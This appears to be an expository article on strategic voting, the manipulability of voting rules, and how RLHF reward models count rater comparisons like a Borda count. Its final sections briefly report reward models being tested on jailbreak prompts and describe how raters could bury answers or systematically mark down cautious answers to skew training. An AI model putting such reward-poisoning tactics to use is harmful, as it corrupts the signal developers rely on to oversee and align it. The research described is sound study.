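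The pair-safe and set-safe conditions are equivalent with three options but can differ with four, as one of Durand's examples shows. Of 19 raters, two rank A, B, C, D; six rank B, A, C, D; five rank C, A, B, D; and six rank D, A, B, C. A is pair-safe but falls half a vote short of being set-safe. If B's six supporters instead report B, C, D, A, then A beats B by seven votes but loses to C by three and to D by five. Maximin still elects A, whose worst defeat is by five. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that overrules the smallest total margin. A ranking with A on top has to overrule both of A's defeats, which total eight votes. The ranking B, C, D, A overrules only A's seven-vote win over B, so B wins.

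These conditions cover every possible lie, including some much less obvious than burial. Smith notes that in the 100-rater example Baldwin's rule still elects A when all 44 raters bury it. C has the lowest Borda score and is eliminated, and A then beats B. But A is not set-safe, and the 44 can defeat it with a cleverer plan. If 34 of them report C, B, A and the other ten report B, C, A, the Borda scores are B 105, C 98 and A 97. A is eliminated first, and B beats C by 56 to 44.

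The super winner condition deals with elimination. Suppose a group wants d to replace A under instant-runoff. In any round that includes both, the raters whose ballots count for A all prefer A to d, so none of them belongs to the group, and A keeps at least its honest total. If that total is above the average in every such round, A never comes last and so is never eliminated.

Any resistant winner is also set-safe, and any set-safe winner is also pair-safe. The super winner condition is independent of all three. A passes only that condition in the 100-rater example, and passes only the other three in another of Durand's examples, which has nine raters and five options. One rater ranks A first, and each of the other four options has two raters who rank it first and A second. A is a resistant winner, so every Condorcet rule elects it and no lie can help its opponents. Instant-runoff removes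 A in the first round even when everybody is honest, because only one rater ranks it first.

The Democrat in the simplified Burlington election fails the super winner test for a similar reason, with 29 first places out of 100 when the test requires at least a third. Instant-runoff's resistance to lies therefore helps most when the majority winner also has many first places.

Failing a test does not prove that an attack will succeed. Suppose five raters rank B, A, C, four rank A, C, B, and two rank C, A, B. A is not pair-safe, because only four raters put it above both rivals and five prefer B to it. Yet maximin and ranked pairs are both immune to manipulation here. B's five supporters could make A lose to C, but B would still lose to C by six to five, because all five already rank B above C. The tests measure only how much damage the liars can do to A, not whether their own candidate could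 then win.

### How much agreement makes a winner safe

Durand compares rules over many profiles using a model that Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent introduced in 1967. Each rater independently holds one common ranking with probability θ (theta), and otherwise holds a ranking drawn at random from all possible rankings. All options are equally popular on average if θ is 0, and everyone agrees if it is 1. For any value above 0, the option at the top of the common ranking is almost certain to be the majority winner once there are enough raters.

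Every standard rule that Durand examines has a threshold value of θ, apart from complications over ties. As the number of raters grows, the probability that some group can change the winner to one it prefers approaches 1 if θ is below the threshold and 0 if θ is above it.

| Rule | Threshold with *m* options | 3 options | 5 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
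| Maximin, ranked pairs | 1/7 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Two-round voting | (*m* − 3)/(5*m* − 3) | 0% | 9% | 15% |
| Kemeny, Baldwin, Nanson | (*m* − 2)/(4*m* − 5) | 14% | 20% | 23% |
| Copeland | 1/4 if *m* is at least 5 | Depends on ties | 25% | 25% |
| Plurality | (*m* − 2)/(3*m* − 2) | 14% | 23% | 29% |
| Borda count | (*m* − 2)/(*m* + 1) | 25% | 50% | 73% |

A lower threshold is better because the winner is then safe with less agreement. With three or four options, Copeland's threshold can lie anywhere from 0 to 1/4, depending on how it breaks ties. In the 100-rater example, B's supporters can force a three-way tie, so they succeed only if ties go to B.

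Several of these thresholds follow from the conditions in the previous table. Let A be the top option in the common ranking. Among raters with random rankings, half prefer a given rival to A, and a third rank A above two given rivals. A is therefore pair-safe if θ + (1 − θ)/3 > (1 − θ)/2, which simplifies to θ > 1/7. It is a resistant winner if θ + (1 − θ)/3 > 1/2, which simplifies to θ > 1/4. In any set of *k* options, A's expected share of first places is θ + (1 − θ)/*k*. This is greater than 1/*k* for any positive θ, so instant-runoff's threshold is 0.

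With three options, 1/7 is also the value of θ at which the share of raters who must bury the majority winner equals the share who can. Suppose the common ranking is A, B, C and θ is 10%. Then 55% of raters prefer A to C, and 45% prefer B to A. To elect B under maximin, slightly more than 10% of all raters must bury A, and a few who rank C, B, A must move B to the top so that C does not win instead. The raters who can bury A are those who truly rank B, A, C, and they make up 15% of the total, which is enough. If θ is 20%, then 20% must bury A, but only about 13% can.

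Unseating the majority winner under the Borda count takes about the same number of liars in this model. But raters who rank C, B, A can also contribute, by moving B to the top and giving it another point. This doubles the number of potential liars and raises the threshold to 1/4. With more options, the threshold keeps rising, because one rater can take more points from A by moving it down several places at once.

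Maximin's big advantage in the 100-rater example therefore depends on C being weak. Because 90 raters preferred A to C, it took 41 false ballots to make A lose to C and a 42nd to elect B. When the third option is nearly as popular as the first two, burying A beneath it takes far fewer false ballots. A choice among several equally good chatbot answers would be closer to this second case.

A threshold describes what happens with very large numbers of raters. With fewer, the probability of manipulability falls gradually as θ rises. Durand proves that, on either side of the threshold, this probability approaches its limit exponentially fast as the number of raters grows, at a rate that depends on the squared distance from the threshold. By that bound, a panel half as far from the threshold needs about four times as many raters for the same assurance. Instant-runoff's threshold of 0 therefore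 gives little assurance to a small panel whose members barely agree.

At exactly 0, a group can often manipulate instant-runoff. In *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*, de Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026) calculate the probability of this when all rankings are random and the number of raters is very large. It is 17% with three options, 50% with five and 96% with fourteen. Maximin and the Borda count do worse. Ki Hang Kim and Fred Roush proved in 1996 that the probability for both approaches 100% with as few as three options.

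Durand deliberately keeps the model simple. It has one common ranking and no rival camps, whereas the 100 raters in Benham's example split into two large groups. Durand argues that the model captures the main factor, which is how far one option stands ahead of the others. The order of the rules in the table largely matches their order on recorded ballots, although the model predicts some less common rules poorly.

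The comparison also depends on which lies the model allows. In Smith's simulations with four options, only raters who ranked a strong rival first and the honest winner second could lie, and only by moving the winner to last place. With random rankings, this worked 43% of the time under maximin and 82% under Copeland. It almost never worked under Black's rule, which elects the majority winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, because the lie usually helped a third option. In a model that Smith considers more realistic, it worked 27% of the time under maximin, 32% under Copeland and 30% under Black's rule. Durand lets everyone who prefers the rival coordinate any lies they like, and Black's rule is then among the most vulnerable Condorcet rules.

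Organising such a group may be unrealistic when there are thousands of raters. De Panafieu and colleagues suggest treating manipulability as a measure of regret, meaning how often some honest raters would discover afterwards that they could have got a better result by lying together. On that reading, the thresholds do not predict how often people will lie. The thresholds also apply only when everyone outside the group stays honest, so they do not cover what happens if A's supporters respond by burying B.

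### Coalition size and the square root of *n*

The thresholds place no limit on how many raters can lie. Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, instead asks how likely it is that a group of at most *B* of the *n* raters could manipulate a vote. For many common rules, including the Borda count, plurality, maximin, ranked pairs, Copeland and instant-runoff, this probability is within a constant factor of *B*/√*n* until it levels off, if all rankings are random.

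The square root appears for the same reason as in coin tossing. If 10,000 raters choose at random between two options, the gap between the totals is typically about 100 votes. One liar can change the result only if the gap is within a vote or so, which happens about 1% of the time. Ten liars are roughly ten times as likely to change it, and the probability levels off once there are about 100. This critical number, about the square root of *n* for *n* raters, is a smaller share of a larger group. It is 10% of 100 raters, 1% of 10,000 and 0.1% of a million.

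The rate is the same for all these rules, so it can't be used to tell which is safest. It does depend on the group's goal. Xia also considers groups that want to elect the option that would have come last. Under the Borda count, plurality and most other rules that award points by position, the probability that such a group can succeed is proportional to (*B*/√*n*) raised to the power *m* − 1. If *B*/√*n* is one tenth and there are four options, that is about one in a thousand, ignoring the constant factor. The group needs all the options to be nearly level, which is much rarer than a near-tie between the top two.

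*A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) examines groups of about √*n* insincere raters. It assumes that raters' rankings are independent, that every ranking has some chance of occurring, and that every option has a real chance of winning. Under these assumptions, a group much smaller than √*n* almost never has any influence, and one much larger can almost always elect whichever option it likes. Between these extremes, the group's power grows smoothly with its size. In simulations of the single transferable vote, which is the same as instant-runoff when there is one winner, a group of about √*n* could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time (Walsh, 2010, *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*).

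This result is consistent with instant-runoff's good record with random rankings, where even a group of unlimited size could manipulate a three-option vote only 17% of the time. That figure counts only groups whose members all want the new winner, while Mossel and colleagues measure a group's power to change the winner, whatever its members prefer. Power is the relevant measure for a company worried about someone who controls a block of accounts, and instant-runoff offers no special protection against it.

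The square-root result applies when the options are about equally popular. If one option has a real lead, the gap grows in proportion to *n*, and so does the number of liars needed. If every group in the 100-rater example were 100 times larger, for a total of 10,000 raters, B's supporters would need 201 liars under the Borda count and 4,101 under maximin, although √*n* is only 100. Unseating a clear majority winner in a large electorate therefore takes many more than √*n* liars, as long as the other ballots are honest.

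The protection can disappear if some of those ballots are corrupt. Xia adds an adversary who sees the ballots and may change a fixed share of them before the group acts. For the same common rules and roughly balanced preferences, the probability of a successful manipulation then stops shrinking as *n* grows, even if the share is tiny and the group has only one member. One per cent of a million ballots is 10,000, ten times the typical gap, so the adversary can usually create a near-tie that a single insincere rater can exploit. Recruiting more raters reduces the influence of a group of fixed size, but not that of a fault affecting a constant percentage of raters.

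### Computational hardness

In the late 1980s, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed another defence. A rule that can be manipulated in principle might be safe in practice if working out a successful lie takes too much computation. Instant-runoff appears to have this protection, because Bartholdi and James Orlin showed in 1991 that deciding whether a voter can manipulate it is *NP-complete*. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly as the number of options grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Researchers have proved similar results about manipulation by groups for many other rules.

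The protection is weak because such results concern the hardest cases with many options. De Panafieu and colleagues cite an exact method for instant-runoff whose running time is proportional to *m*! × *n*, where *m*! is the number of possible rankings. With five options there are only 120 rankings, so a computer can easily handle thousands of raters. With ten there are about 3.6 million, which is slower but still feasible. The number becomes prohibitive at around twenty options, but few votes on text or policy involve ranking that many.

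Even with many options, most cases may be easy to solve. Earlier work by Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer, which Walsh (2009) describes in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, showed that for a large class of rules a group is usually either too small to matter or large enough to elect anyone easily. Only groups of around √*n* are in doubt. The change in that range is smooth, which Mossel and colleagues take as evidence that these cases are not especially hard, because in other computational problems the hardest cases often cluster where the answer switches abruptly from no to yes. This is suggestive but not a proof. Walsh's simulations also suggest this, since the work needed to find a manipulation, or to rule one out, fell as the group grew.

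A group may not need to solve the general problem. In the 100-rater example, if all 44 of B's supporters put A last, B wins under the Borda count, maximin and ranked pairs, and the supporters don't have to calculate anything. They do need to know that A is the main threat and that C has no chance, which they could learn from an opinion poll. The hardness results assume that manipulators already know every ballot, so secrecy is a separate obstacle, and often a more serious one.

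Complexity may still discourage people from voting insincerely. De Panafieu and colleagues point to laboratory evidence that voters under instant-runoff can find it too difficult to work out a useful lie. That is a limit of human patience, so it would not apply to someone using software to cast the ballots.

After a vote, an auditor may want to know the smallest number of ballots that would have changed the winner, since this shows how much error or fraud the result could survive. Mossel and colleagues point out that their findings are also relevant to this calculation, and that here it helps if the problem is easy to compute. If it were hard, a voting rule that was difficult to manipulate could also make it difficult for the auditor to tell whether manipulation had succeeded.

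## What happens when every rater is strategic

The counts of liars so far all assume that everyone else is honest. In the 100-rater example, where A narrowly beats B and 90 raters put C last, B's 44 supporters can elect B under the Borda count, maximin or ranked pairs if they all bury A. But A's 46 supporters can also bury B. The table shows who wins under those three rules.

| | B's supporters are honest | B's supporters bury A |
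|---|---|---|
| A's supporters are honest | A | B |
| A's supporters bury B | A | C |

When both groups bury, C beats A by 54 to 46 and B by 56 to 44. C is now the majority winner on the reported ballots, so every Condorcet rule elects it. The Borda count also elects C, with 110 points to 97 for A and 93 for B. Burial has no effect on plurality or instant-runoff here, so both still elect A.

Either group could prevent this result by voting honestly, but the other group's candidate would then win, so each would prefer the other to back down. Burying B never helps A's supporters directly, because A wins only when B's supporters vote honestly, and A would then win without the burying. It can still work as a threat. If B's supporters are sure that A's will bury B, they do better to vote honestly and accept A than to end up with C.

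### Nash equilibrium and strong equilibrium

Game theorists look for sets of ballots that nobody has a reason to change. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no rater can get a better outcome by changing only their own ballot. In a *strong equilibrium*, no group of any size can change its ballots together and get an outcome that all its members prefer. Mutual burial is a Nash equilibrium under a Condorcet rule, because C's leads are too large for one rater to overturn. It isn't a strong equilibrium, because five of B's supporters could return to honest ballots, and A would beat both rivals by 51 to 49.

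Nash equilibrium rules out very little in a large vote. Meir, Lev and Rosenschein (2014) point out in *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* that under plurality with at least three voters, any option can win in a Nash equilibrium, even one that everybody ranks last. If everyone votes for that option, no single voter can change the result, so none has a reason to vote differently.

One way to remove such cases is to assume that voting takes a little effort, so people abstain when their vote makes no difference. Desmedt and Elkind (2018), in *Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstentions*, show that some bad equilibria survive this assumption. In one of their examples, all four voters like A best, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to B. If the first two vote for B and the others for C, a coin toss settles the tie. Any voter who switched to A would make their least favourite candidate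 win, so nobody switches and A gets no votes.

Strong equilibrium is far more selective. Sertel and Sanver (2004), in *Strong equilibrium outcomes of voting games are the generalized Condorcet winners*, prove that under plurality, instant-runoff and several other rules, the options that can win in a strong equilibrium are exactly the majority winners. This follows easily for any rule that always elects an option ranked first by more than half the raters. If X wins but most raters prefer Y, those raters can all put Y first and elect it, so X's win is not a strong equilibrium. If A is the majority winner and everybody puts A first, any group that prefers another option is a minority, so A still has more than half the first places whatever that group does.

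This result assumes a great deal of coordination, since raters must know one another's preferences and be able to form any alliance that suits them, including alliances between people with different favourites. The equilibrium in the proof is also odd because, in the 100-rater example, B's supporters put A first. They have no positive reason to do this, but they would gain nothing by stopping.

### Approval voting

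*Approval voting* does not need such strange ballots. Each rater approves as many options as they like, and the option with the most approvals wins. A ballot is sincere if the rater prefers every option they approve to every option they don't. A rater who ranks A, B, C has two useful sincere ballots, A alone or A and B, and can switch between them strategically without misstating their ranking.

Brams and Sanver (2005), in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*, prove that a majority winner can always win in a strong equilibrium where every ballot is sincere in this sense, and that no other option can win outright in such an equilibrium. In the equilibrium for A, raters who put A last approve only their favourite, and everyone else approves A and whatever they like better. In the 100-rater example, A gets 95 approvals, B gets 44 and C gets 10. If the 49 raters who prefer B to A all approve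 B and none approve A, A still wins by 51 to 49.

Approval voting avoids the outcome of mutual burial, a win for C, if the ballots are sincere, meaning that nobody approves an option they like less than one they leave out. The 46 raters who put A first and C last will then approve A and not C, and only ten raters prefer C to A, so A gets more approvals than C.

However, it does not guarantee that A wins. Suppose A's supporters expect B to win and approve both A and B, while the five voters who rank C, A, B approve only C. B then has 95 approvals and A has 46. If only A's supporters change their ballots, by dropping B, B still leads by 49 to 46. If only the other five change theirs, by adding A, B leads by 95 to 51. The two groups have to act together to elect A. Brams and Sanver give a starker case with seven voters and five options, in which the winner has three approvals and would lose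 every head-to-head contest. The other four voters each approve a different one of the remaining options, and none of them can change the result alone.

Brams and Sanver do not regard this as a defect. They think acceptability should count for more than head-to-head majorities, and that an option most people approve deserves to win. But in the seven-voter case, only three people approve the winner. The other four agree that it is the worst option and have failed to unite behind an alternative.

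They also argue that Condorcet rules do worse than approval voting, because no Condorcet rule is sure to elect the majority winner in equilibrium. Their proof shows only that honest rankings are sometimes not an equilibrium, which is already well known. A Condorcet rule still elects the majority winner in a strong equilibrium where everybody ranks that option first. The advantage of approval voting is that raters can reach such an equilibrium without reporting a false order.

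### The Leader Rule

*Strategic approval voting in a large electorate* (Laslier, 2006) removes the need for alliances. Each voter sees a forecast of the scores and chooses the ballot with the best expected result. The forecast is slightly uncertain because any given approval has a small chance of going unrecorded.

A ballot matters only when the top options are within a vote of each other, so voters can ignore all other cases. Suppose the forecast puts A first, B second and C third. If B or C comes close to winning, its rival will most probably be A, so a voter should approve either one only if they prefer it to A. If A is in a close race, its rival will most probably be B, so a voter should approve A only if they prefer it to B. Under the *Leader Rule*, a voter therefore approves every option they prefer to the expected winner, and approves the expected winner if they prefer it to the expected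 runner-up.

If everyone follows this rule, the leader's score is the number of voters who prefer it to the runner-up, and any other option's score is the number who prefer it to the leader. Laslier concludes that if an equilibrium has no ties, its winner must be the majority winner. In the 100-rater example, a forecast with A first and B second leads to 51 approvals for A, 49 for B and 10 for C, which confirms the forecast. If the forecast wrongly puts B first and A second, the approvals are the same, so the next forecast will be right.

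Voters need much less information for this than for a strong equilibrium, since they only have to know which two options are ahead. But they must all believe the same forecast, the electorate must be large, and errors in recording votes must be independent. Uncertainty about turnout would break the independence assumption, because a voter who stays at home takes away several approvals at once.

*Voter coordination in elections* (Durand, Macé and Núñez, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion for large elections with three candidates. Under approval voting, there is always an equilibrium that elects the majority winner, and the rule guarantees better outcomes for voters overall than plurality does.

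### Voting in stages

Another way to help raters coordinate is to split the decision into a series of votes and announce each result before the next. Richard McKelvey and Richard Niemi showed in 1978 that the majority winner always wins if each vote is between two alternatives and everyone looks ahead.

Suppose, for example, that the 100 voters in the simplified Burlington election first decide whether to accept the Democrat and, if they refuse, choose between the Republican and the Progressive. Only 29 like the Democrat best, so if voters compared the Democrat with their own favourite, the other 71 would refuse. But everyone can see that the Progressive would win the second vote by 63 to 37. The first vote is therefore in effect between the Democrat and the Progressive, and the Democrat wins it by 66 to 34.

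The same reasoning works for any number of stages. In the last vote nobody has a reason to lie, so its result is predictable. The vote before it is then a choice between two known results, and so on back to the first vote. Because the majority winner beats every other option, the side that leads to it wins at each stage.

Raters must know which option would win each majority vote and trust everyone else to reason the same way. Meir and colleagues note that people usually fail at this kind of backward reasoning.

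Bag, Sabourian and Winter (2007) extend the idea to votes on more than two options at a time. If the group removes one option per round and casts fresh ballots each time, strategic voters elect the majority winner in the only equilibrium. If there is none, the winner always comes from the Smith set. Both conditions matter, since a plurality vote followed by a runoff can fail to elect the majority winner.

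Letting people vote one after another on a single plurality ballot doesn't have the same effect. The majority's choice always wins when there are two options, whatever the order of voting. Desmedt and Elkind give an example with three options in which seven voters fail to elect the majority winner. The first three voters rank the options A, C, B, the next two rank them B, C, A, and the last two rank them C, B, A. C is the majority winner because it beats A by 4 to 3 and B by 5 to 2. The voters all know each other's preferences, and each would rather toss a coin between their best and worst options than accept the middle one.

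If the first three all vote for A, the other four will all vote for B, and B will win. So the first voter abstains, which leaves A with two votes. One of B's supporters then votes for A, their *least* favourite, and the other votes for B. A now has three votes, and the last two voters have to vote for B to stop A from winning outright. A and B tie, and C gets no votes.

### Repeated polls and changing ballots

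An equilibrium is of little use if raters never reach it, so researchers also simulate groups whose members repeatedly adjust their ballots after seeing the current result.

Kloeckner (2022) tests the Leader Rule in this way in *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting*. In one example with four options and 6,131 voters, A is the majority winner, but the lead in successive polls passes from B to D to C and back to B, with A second every time. Just over half the voters prefer A to whichever option is leading, but about two thirds prefer the next option in the cycle to that leader, so that option takes the lead. More than two thirds of the 12 possible forecasts of the top two lead into this loop. One rigged poll at the start can therefore keep A from ever winning, even if all the later polls are accurate.

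Such cases are rare if voters follow the Leader Rule strictly. Kloeckner generated 100,000 random electorates with six options for each of several methods of generating preferences. Among those with a majority winner, between 0% and 1.3% had a loop or an equilibrium that sometimes or always elected another option. The share rose to between 3% and 15% when voters refused to approve options below a personal limit, even when approving them would have been useful. When voters and options lie along a line and voters prefer nearer options, loops never occur under strict use of the rule, but they were most common in this case when voters had personal limits.

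Under Condorcet rules, burial can cause similar loops. Kloeckner considers voters who bury their second choice if it was the majority winner in the last poll, and otherwise vote honestly. In the 100-rater example, A would win the first poll, B the second, A the third, and so on without end, so the winner would depend on whether the number of polls was odd or even.

Plurality voting can loop too. Kloeckner describes 37 voters, of whom 14 support C, 13 support B and 10 support A. The supporters of A and B all dislike C. When a poll shows C just ahead of B, A's supporters switch to B, which then leads by 23 to 14. A's supporters then conclude that B is safe and return to A, which puts C ahead again.

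These loops depend on many voters changing their votes at once. Kloeckner shows that they can survive even if some voters don't react, as in one approval voting example where 15% of voters ignore each poll. If people change their plurality votes one at a time, each making the best immediate change, Meir and colleagues report that the process always settles into a Nash equilibrium, though it may be a poor one. In their example, A has 45 votes, B has 40 and C has 15. No single C supporter can change the result by switching, so none has a reason to abandon C.

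Meir and colleagues get more plausible behaviour by assuming that voters do not fully trust the poll. Each voter considers a range of results close to the reported one, without assigning them probabilities, and avoids voting for a candidate if voting for another would never lead to a worse outcome in that range and would sometimes lead to a better one. C's supporters then switch to whichever of A and B they prefer. Under this model, voters who start by voting honestly quickly reach an equilibrium.

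### Are the outcomes better or worse?

Meir and colleagues simulate only plurality voting, and find that strategic voting generally produces a better winner than honest voting. This makes sense because honest plurality voting wastes so many votes. Strategic voters usually compromise, so the count includes some information about second choices.

A single liar tends to do harm under other rules. Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka (2022), in *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules*, simulated small panels in which one member knew all the other ballots and lied in whatever way helped them most. They judged each outcome by how highly the members ranked the winner, using the average rank, the rank given by the least satisfied member, and a compromise between the two. The lie usually made the outcome worse. Plurality was one of the few rules under which it consistently improved the outcome,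 but plurality was still the worst rule overall.

Ianovski and colleagues describe simulations by Aki Lehtinen in which every voter is strategic but has imperfect information about the support for three candidates. Under plurality, strategic voting raised the chance of electing the candidate with the greatest total benefit from about 35% to as much as 95%. It also raised the chance under the Borda count, and hardly changed it under approval voting. Voters who care strongly about a choice are more willing to lie about it, so their ballots convey some of the strength of their feelings. However, strategic voting also made the rules less likely to elect the majority winner. Whether it improved the results therefore depends on whether strength of feeling should count, which people have long disputed.

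It can also matter whether one or both sides are strategic. In a model by Chen and Yang that Ianovski and colleagues discuss, members of one party may vote in the other party's primary to try to get an extreme candidate nominated. The outcome is worst when only these outside voters are strategic and best when everyone is, because the party's own members respond by uniting behind a moderate. Mutual burial has the opposite effect. When A's supporters respond to burial with burial, they add to the support for C, the option both groups like least.

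### Raters who share a goal

It might seem that these problems would disappear if everyone wanted the same thing. Condorcet's jury theorem appears to support this. For an odd number *n* of independent raters, each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

Σ *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where the sum runs over every *k* greater than *n*/2. When *p* is above one half, this approaches 1 as raters are added. Besides independence, which panels of AI judges may lack, the theorem assumes that each rater votes for the answer that seems right to them. In 1996 David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed that this can be irrational even when all the raters want only the correct answer.

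Suppose three raters decide by majority whether an essay contains a factual error, and half of all essays contain one. Each rater independently suspects an error in 90% of the essays that have one and in 40% of those that don't. A rater who suspects an error has a 69% chance of being right, so voting "error" seems to be the honest choice.

But that vote changes the verdict only if the other two raters disagree with each other. If they vote honestly, one of them has found nothing wrong, and a rater misses a real error only 10% of the time. Given all three impressions, the chance of an error is 46%, so the suspicious rater should vote "no error". If one rater always votes "no error" and the others stay honest, the panel's accuracy rises from 81% to 82.5%.

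Majority rule does not suit the evidence here, because suspicions are common and often wrong, while a clean report is fairly reliable. The panel should therefore find an error only if all three raters suspect one. Under that rule, honest voting is an equilibrium and accuracy is about 83%. Austen-Smith and Banks found that honest voting is rational only in special cases like this, where the required number of votes is the best one for the evidence.

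In 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer applied the same reasoning to juries that must be unanimous to convict. Suppose each of 12 jurors reads the evidence correctly 80% of the time, starts with even odds of guilt, and wants to convict only if guilt is at least 90% certain. If the other 11 vote honestly and all vote to convict, the odds of guilt are about a million to one, even for a juror whose own reading points to innocence. That juror's vote affects the verdict only in this case, so the juror should vote to convict.

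If every juror reasoned like this, a unanimous verdict would give no information about guilt. In equilibrium, jurors whose evidence points to innocence therefore vote to convict only some of the time, about 58%. The table compares this with honest voting and with a rule that requires only seven votes, under which honest voting is an equilibrium.

| Rule and behaviour | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants convicted |
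|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, honest jurors | Almost none | 7% |
| Unanimity, strategic jurors | 0.7% | 35% |
| Seven votes of 12, honest jurors | 0.4% | 98% |

Strategic jurors convict more innocent people and far fewer guilty ones under unanimity than under the seven-vote rule. As the jury grows, the share of innocent defendants convicted levels off at about 0.8% under unanimity but falls towards zero under majority rule.

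Jurors who share a goal can avoid much of this by telling one another what they think of the evidence before they vote. Raters who work separately cannot, but the organiser can choose a vote threshold that fits the evidence. If the raters share the organiser's aim and know that the threshold is the best one, none of them can improve the verdict by misreporting what they saw.

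## How training on human comparisons counts votes

People who rate chatbot answers choose between two at a time. Developers combine many thousands of these choices into a single standard of quality, and the method they use is in effect a voting rule.

The method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), has two steps. The developer first counts the raters' votes by fitting a *reward model* to their choices. This model gives every answer a numerical score. Further training then makes the language model produce high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

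### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the Bradley–Terry model puts the probability that a rater prefers A at

P(A beats B) = *e*^(*r*(A)) / (*e*^(*r*(A)) + *e*^(*r*(B))).

The chance that a rater picks one option over another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The developer chooses the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

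The formula treats disagreement as random error around a scale that all raters share. If raters want different things, no such scale exists, but fitting the formula still produces scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that these scores rank the answers as the Borda count would. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

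The proof starts from the fact that, at the best fit, no small change to any one score can improve matters. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this means that for every answer A,

Σ P(A beats X) = Σ (share of raters who prefer A to X),

where both sums run over all the other answers X. The left side is what the model predicts and the right side is what the raters said. Multiplied by the number of raters, the right side is the number of votes A collects across all its head-to-head contests, which is its Borda count.

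Suppose A has a higher fitted score than B. The model then predicts that A will beat B more than half the time, and that A will win more often than B against each of the other answers. This makes the left side larger for A than for B, so A's Borda count is larger too. Ranking answers by fitted score must therefore give the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the balance condition to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

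### Five raters and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows how a Borda count can override a majority. Two of five raters rank red, green, blue, and the other three rank blue, red, green. Blue beats each rival by three votes to two. But red gets five votes against green and two against blue, so it wins the Borda count with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2.

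Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these raters' comparisons, with green's score set at 0, gives red a score of about 1.55 and blue about 1.24. The fitted scores therefore rank red above blue, even though blue wins the contest between them.

| Contest | Raters who agree | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red beats green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue beats green | 60% | 78% |
| Blue beats red | 60% | 42% |

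No set of scores can match all three rows. Red's unanimous win over green raises red's score, and a higher score for red also raises it against blue.

The second step of training can magnify the error. In the idealised version that Halpern and colleagues analyse, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times *e*^(β*r*), where β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the three colours start equally likely and β is 1, the model answers red 51% of the time and blue 38%. If β is 10, it answers red about 95% of the time.

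A defender of Borda could argue that red deserves to win because nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broad acceptance over deep support, and note the usual complaint that it rewards bland answers. It also does not protect people with a great deal at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users are well off and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. With only two options, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out, even though the information would help poorer users far more than it would bother the rest.

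Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on a public dataset in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the more harmless answer in the other half. They tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data and 25% for a model trained on both. The two sets of instructions acted like two groups of voters, though many other ways of combining them would also have given a figure between 4% and 52%. A separate test on artificial data bears more directly on the theorem, because the fitted scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from the average benefit to users.

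### How a rater buries an answer

Because training counts votes as Borda did, Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters can have a reason to misreport. When raters compare pairs, burial means giving a false answer about a pair that doesn't include one's favourite. If two of blue's three supporters say they prefer green to red, red drops to 5 points and blue wins with 6. These false answers help the majority winner, but in the earlier 100-rater example, burial by three raters was enough to defeat one.

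Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, argue that strategic behaviour matters less when the number of possible answers is enormous and the result is a scoring rule instead of one winner. Each rater sees only a few pairs and can't count on being shown the one that matters. This makes it hard to bury a particular answer, but a reward model must also score answers that nobody has rated, based on their resemblance to rated ones. A group that always marks down cautious answers, for example, can lower the scores of cautious answers it never sees.

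### The choice of pairs

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that every pair of answers is equally likely to come up. In practice, a language model usually generates the answers, and it produces some kinds far more often than others. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem for this case, in which the fitted scores rank answers by how often each would beat a random draw from the source, provided the developer draws both answers in each pair from that same source.

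For the five raters, the winner depends on the mix of colours among the answers drawn, even if no rater changes their mind. Red gets the top score if green makes up more than a fifth of those answers, and blue gets it if green makes up less. A language model that often rephrases the same poor answer can therefore change which good answer wins.

One remedy, which Halpern and colleagues credit to Ariel Procaccia and others, gives less weight to answers that have many near-duplicates, so adding another paraphrase makes little difference to the scores. The developer still has to choose how to measure similarity, and different measures can give different weights.

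If the majorities form a cycle, the choice of pairs can decide the ranking, as *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. The three raters who rank A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B produce such a cycle. If all pairs are sampled evenly, the three options get the same score. But if the developer collects comparisons only of A with B and of B with C, the model ranks A above B and B above C, because two thirds of raters prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C. It then predicts that 80% of raters would prefer A to C, when only a third do. Leaving out a different pair would have put a different option on top.

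### Restoring the majority winner

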